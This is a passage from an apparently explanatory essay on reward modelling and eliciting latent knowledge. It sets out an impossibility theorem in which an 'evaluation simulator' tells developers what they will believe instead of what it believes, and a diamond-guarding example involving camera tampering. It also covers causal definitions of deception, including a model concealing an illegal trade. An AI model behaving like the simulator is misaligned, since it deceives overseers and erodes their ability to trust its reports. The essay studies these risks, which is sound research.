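| Accuracy with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The gap between the rows grows from 4.8 points to 9.8. Both features are relevant here, so removing every irrelevant feature would not close the gap. The correlation between these two features is 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

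### When length does improve an answer

The methods above treat length as irrelevant, but a proof may need more steps and a summary fewer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the similar example that the best degree of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing. Suppose half of all prompts ask for proofs, where each extra unit of length raises people's ratings by one point, and half ask for summaries, where it lowers them by one point. An experiment that lengthened answers at random would find an average effect of zero. A reward model without a length term would match that average but misjudge the effect of length on every prompt.

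The developer could avoid this mistake by estimating the effect separately for each type of prompt. But the reward model would then have to keep information about the type of prompt, which the training step against confounding by users' aims is meant to remove. That information can mislead the model about users' aims, but the model also needs it to judge how long an answer should be.

Length is also hard to separate from features that matter, such as completeness. Complete answers are usually long, so the records contain few short, complete ones. A rewriter that shortens a complete answer may have to leave something out, and the change in people's judgement would then reflect the omission as well as the length.

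How much a developer can learn about a feature's effect on the score therefore depends on the feature. If the developer can edit it by itself, like the final answer to a mathematics problem, a direct test shows how the score responds. If the feature is known but editing it also changes other features, double rewriting gives an estimate that is only as good as its assumption about the rewriter's errors. For features that nobody has identified, the evidence is better accuracy on new benchmarks, which is encouraging but could have other causes. CausalRM's low sensitivity to length and to one stock phrase is weak evidence about its sensitivity to a trick that no one has thought to test.

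If a perfect experiment padded randomly chosen answers and people rated them higher, length would be a real cause of their ratings, and a reward model that ignored length would predict those ratings less well. The developer would still have to decide whether the raters wanted longer answers or had mistaken length for quality.

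## Questions humans cannot check: truth and the human's judgement of truth

Even a reward model that predicted people's judgements perfectly would repeat their mistakes. This matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a program contains a flaw too subtle for its engineers to find. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows in such cases. In 2026, researchers used causal influence diagrams to define the problem and proved that feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee a solution.

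### A day's sunshine that nobody measured

Suppose a system receives temperature and humidity readings from a weather station, and its developers ask it whether the sun shone that day. The developers have only the temperature readings, so they use those to judge whether the sun shone. The system's reward is 1 if its answer matches their judgement and 0 otherwise.

```
sunshine → temperature → judgement → reward
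sunshine → humidity → answer → reward
           temperature → answer
```

Temperature is an observable variable because the developers observe it. Sunshine and humidity are latent, meaning hidden from the developers, although the system can read the humidity. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward because the developers can calculate the reward only from what they observe.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability, given its readings and its model of the world. A system may give an honest answer that is false because its humidity sensor is broken or, even if its sensors work, because it has learned the wrong relationship between humidity and sunshine. A policy is honest if all its answers are, and an agent is honest if it follows an honest policy under all conditions.

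The developers in this example can reward only agreement with their own judgement. If they could reward true answers, they would also be rewarding honest ones. A system that is 70 per cent sure the sun shone would then have an expected reward of 0.7 for saying so and 0.3 for denying it.

### Two agents with the same training record

Suppose training includes only clear, warm, dry days and overcast, cool, humid days. The developers judge all of them correctly. After training, a warm wind brings days that are overcast and humid but warm.

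| Day | Did the sun shine? | Developers' judgement | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and warm (in training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overcast and cool (in training) | No | No | No | No |
| Overcast and warm (new) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The honest agent reports its belief about the sun, while the evaluation simulator reports what it predicts the developers will judge to be true. Both earn the maximum reward on every training day, so perfect feedback gives no reason to prefer one to the other. They differ only on the new days, when the simulator reports that the sun shone even though it has evidence from the humidity that the sun did not.

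Christiano and his co-authors reached this point with a different example, an AI system that guards a diamond. A network predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the network must somehow represent the tampering, so the developers add a second output, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answers.

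The reporter might become a direct translator, which puts the network's understanding into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. A human simulator would again give the system an incentive to tamper with the camera whenever this would fool people. Christiano and colleagues note that the two reporters have identical training loss even if people never make a mistake, and that any mistake gives the simulator a lower loss.

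In the weather example, if a tenth of the training days were overcast and warm, the honest agent would average 0.9 and the simulator 1.0. We would no longer need Everitt's notion of an incentive to explain the dishonesty, because agreeing with a wrong judgement earns more reward. More generally, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can predict, every agent that maximises the reward under all the training conditions is dishonest. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. If the developers recorded the wrong judgement on a random tenth of days, honest answers would average 0.9, and no other policy could do better.

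### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns training strategies, which have three parts:

- An objective, which the developers calculate from observable variables.
- A procedure for collecting data, which chooses conditions and policies to try and records the observable results.
- An algorithm that takes an initial agent and the data and returns a trained agent.

An agent here is a rule that gives a policy for each possible change in the environment. It is robustly capable under a set of conditions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under each one. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, given what the developers know, it might return either.

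Suppose that:

1. The objective rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions.
3. The evaluator makes mistakes under some other condition.
4. The strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

Then the strategy may return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares an objective that rewards the most probable answer about the sun, given the agent's readings, with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same policies maximise both. An agent that maximises agreement under every condition, including those outside training, is robustly capable in training by either standard, so an indifferent strategy may return it. On overcast, warm days this agent gives the evaluator's answer, which it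 does not believe.

The proof is short because it relies heavily on the fourth condition. The theorem shows that a risk exists but not how probable it is. Real training methods may favour some agents over others that behave identically in training. They might favour honest agents, but this gives developers no guarantee if they do not know about it.

The theorem would still apply if the evaluator were, for example, a panel of experts with AI assistants, as long as the panel made mistakes under some condition outside training. Better evaluators make mistakes under fewer such conditions. Collecting more data under the training conditions does not help, because the two agents would give the same answers to all the new questions.

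### Why there is no path to cut

In the earlier cases, the agent could influence how people judged it, and a path-specific objective could remove the reward for doing so. Here, the system's answer affects neither the sunshine nor the developers' judgement, and it affects the reward only through the direct arrow from answer to reward. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive over the judgement, but it can still get more reward by giving an answer it believes to be false.

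The developers want a path from sunshine to the reward that bypasses their judgement, so that a true answer earns more reward than a false one even when they are mistaken. A path-specific objective can keep or remove existing paths, but it cannot add this one. If we hold the answer and the judgement fixed and change only the sunshine, the reward stays the same. The developers could add the missing path by installing a sunshine recorder, but then sunshine would no longer be latent. No such instrument exists for a question that nobody can check.

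Cutting the path through the judgement would make matters worse. Sunshine affects the standard for a good answer only through that path, so without it the feedback would contain no information about the sun.

### Deception as an intended effect

An earlier attempt to make agents honest did rely on cutting paths. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and Everitt defined deception in causal models of games and used path-specific objectives to prevent it. As Sahbane and colleagues restate the definition, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

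1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the proposition.

The definition of belief refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. The test for intention is the same as for the game seller, namely whether another policy would have done as well if the effect had been guaranteed anyway.

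The earlier game in which a weak agent defends to look strong meets all three conditions. The opponent does not attack, but would if it could observe the weakness, so it falsely believes that the agent is strong. If the opponent were never going to attack, the agent would earn 3 by acting honestly and 2.9 by always defending, so the agent intends to prevent the attack. The third condition holds because the agent defends whether it is strong or weak. By the behavioural definition, it therefore has no belief about its own strength, even though it observes that strength.

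Cutting the agent's influence on the opponent made the agent honest in that game, but it would have no effect in the weather example. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites a consequence of the definition of intention, that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it cannot influence. The simulator does not influence the developers' judgement, so it does not deceive them in this sense. It repeats a mistake they have already made, so an agent can avoid deception and still not be honest.

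*From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) applies the definition's three conditions to language models. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops the requirement of intention and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This is easier to test because nobody has to establish why the system sent the signal, but it groups together behaviour with very different causes.

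*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that tosses two coins to produce a stated plan. One coin determines whether the plan includes trading on inside information, and the other whether it includes admitting this to the user. A quarter of the time, the plan is to trade and conceal the trade. This plan looks deceptive, but the program did not select concealment for its effect on anyone.

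To detect a preference for misleading people, Shkolnikov compares two falsehoods. A model that has made an illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, while a model that has not traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model favours the false denial but not the false confession, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to its choice. In his experiments on two families of openly available models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, but other tests showed that what the recipient knew could affect the model's preference for deceiving. The second finding is closer to what the causal definition requires, though it does not show that the model originated the aim of deceiving.

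### What a capable agent must have learned

Asking a system for honest answers about the sun makes sense only if the system has a belief about the sun. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect sufficiently adaptable agents to have such beliefs. The definition of an agent in the impossibility theorem is also based on this result.

The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value. Examples are fixing the temperature at 20 degrees and adding 5 degrees to it. The agent knows which change has occurred, or the probabilities of several possible changes, and has to act well without retraining. Its regret is the highest possible expected utility minus the expected utility it achieves.

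If an agent has zero regret under all mixtures of local interventions, its policies are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility, including variables the agent does not observe. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal relationships.

A simple case shows how choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent has to predict, without any readings, whether the sun will shine, and earns 1 if it is right. Let p be the usual probability of sunshine, which we do not know. We tell the agent that an intervention will block the sun with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The probability of sunshine is then:

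```
(1 − q) × p
```

An optimal agent switches its answer from "sun" to "no sun" when (1 − q)p falls below 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The proof uses such switching points to recover the whole model.

Interventions also show which way the causal arrows point. If we tell the agent that somebody has warmed the thermometer by hand, it should stop treating a high reading as evidence of sunshine. An agent that thought warmth caused sunshine would respond differently. Records of temperature and sunshine alone generally don't show which direction is right.

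The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the state of the world. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average. The original proof also requires that the agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment, as in the weather example. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals. It also shows that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without having learned how its actions change the world.

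If the readings always determine whether the sun shone, the result implies that an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones once its regret is low enough. The true model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and the agent's model approaches the true one as its regret falls. At some point the agent's model must therefore give the correct answer a probability above one half, and from then on its best guess is always correct.

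This establishes what a capable agent knows, but not what it will say. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract a causal model from a sufficiently robust agent, which might make it easier to apply causal definitions of deception and other harms. But they assume that the agent's utility function is known, and in the weather example the developers do not know whether the agent is maximising truth or agreement. If they took the simulator's answers as reports of its beliefs, they would conclude that it expected sunshine on overcast, warm days. The simulator may understand the weather as well as the honest agent does, and it must also understand the developers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how far past behaviour can predict an agent's actions in new environments, even if we assume that a world model guides the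 agent.

### Strategies that the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem does not cover strategies that look inside the system. An honest agent and a simulator may give the same answers in training but compute them differently, and feedback could depend on that difference. Some evidence suggests that the necessary information is present. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues, who found they could recover truth-related information from patterns in language models' internal activity without training on labels of the models' internal states.

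However, a pattern that matches the truth on questions people can check may also match what people believe about them. In the weather example, the developers' judgement matches the actual sunshine throughout training, so they cannot tell from those days' data which of the two an internal signal represents. They would need another reason to trust their interpretation, such as a test on days when they secretly had a sunshine recorder.

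It may also be unclear what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs depend much more on context than those of people or animals, and that a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Shkolnikov gives a case in which the model has no earlier choice to report. A model agrees to pick a secret number and is later asked what it is. Every run is identical until that question, when random sampling begins. If the runs then produce different numbers, the model cannot have chosen those numbers beforehand.

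A second possibility is to train on behaviour but favour honest agents over simulators with the same training record. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one such proposal for the diamond example. When different events would produce the same footage, a human simulator gives the same answer for each, whereas a direct translator distinguishes between them. The developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers, by using the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the footage.

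*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in deployment to answer as if its evaluator were ideal. This might work if the model extends the pattern from weaker evaluators to a perfect one. But the model could instead learn to imitate the best evaluator it had in training, including that evaluator's mistakes on harder questions.

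All these proposals assume that the developers' question has a counterpart in the system's model of the world. In the diamond example, a person might ask whether the diamond is in the vault, while the network represents what is at each point in space. Translating between the two is straightforward in principle. The impossibility theorem assumes that the agent's model has the same variables as the true one, so the issue does not arise there. If a system's model contained nothing corresponding to sunshine, the definition would not determine which answer was honest.
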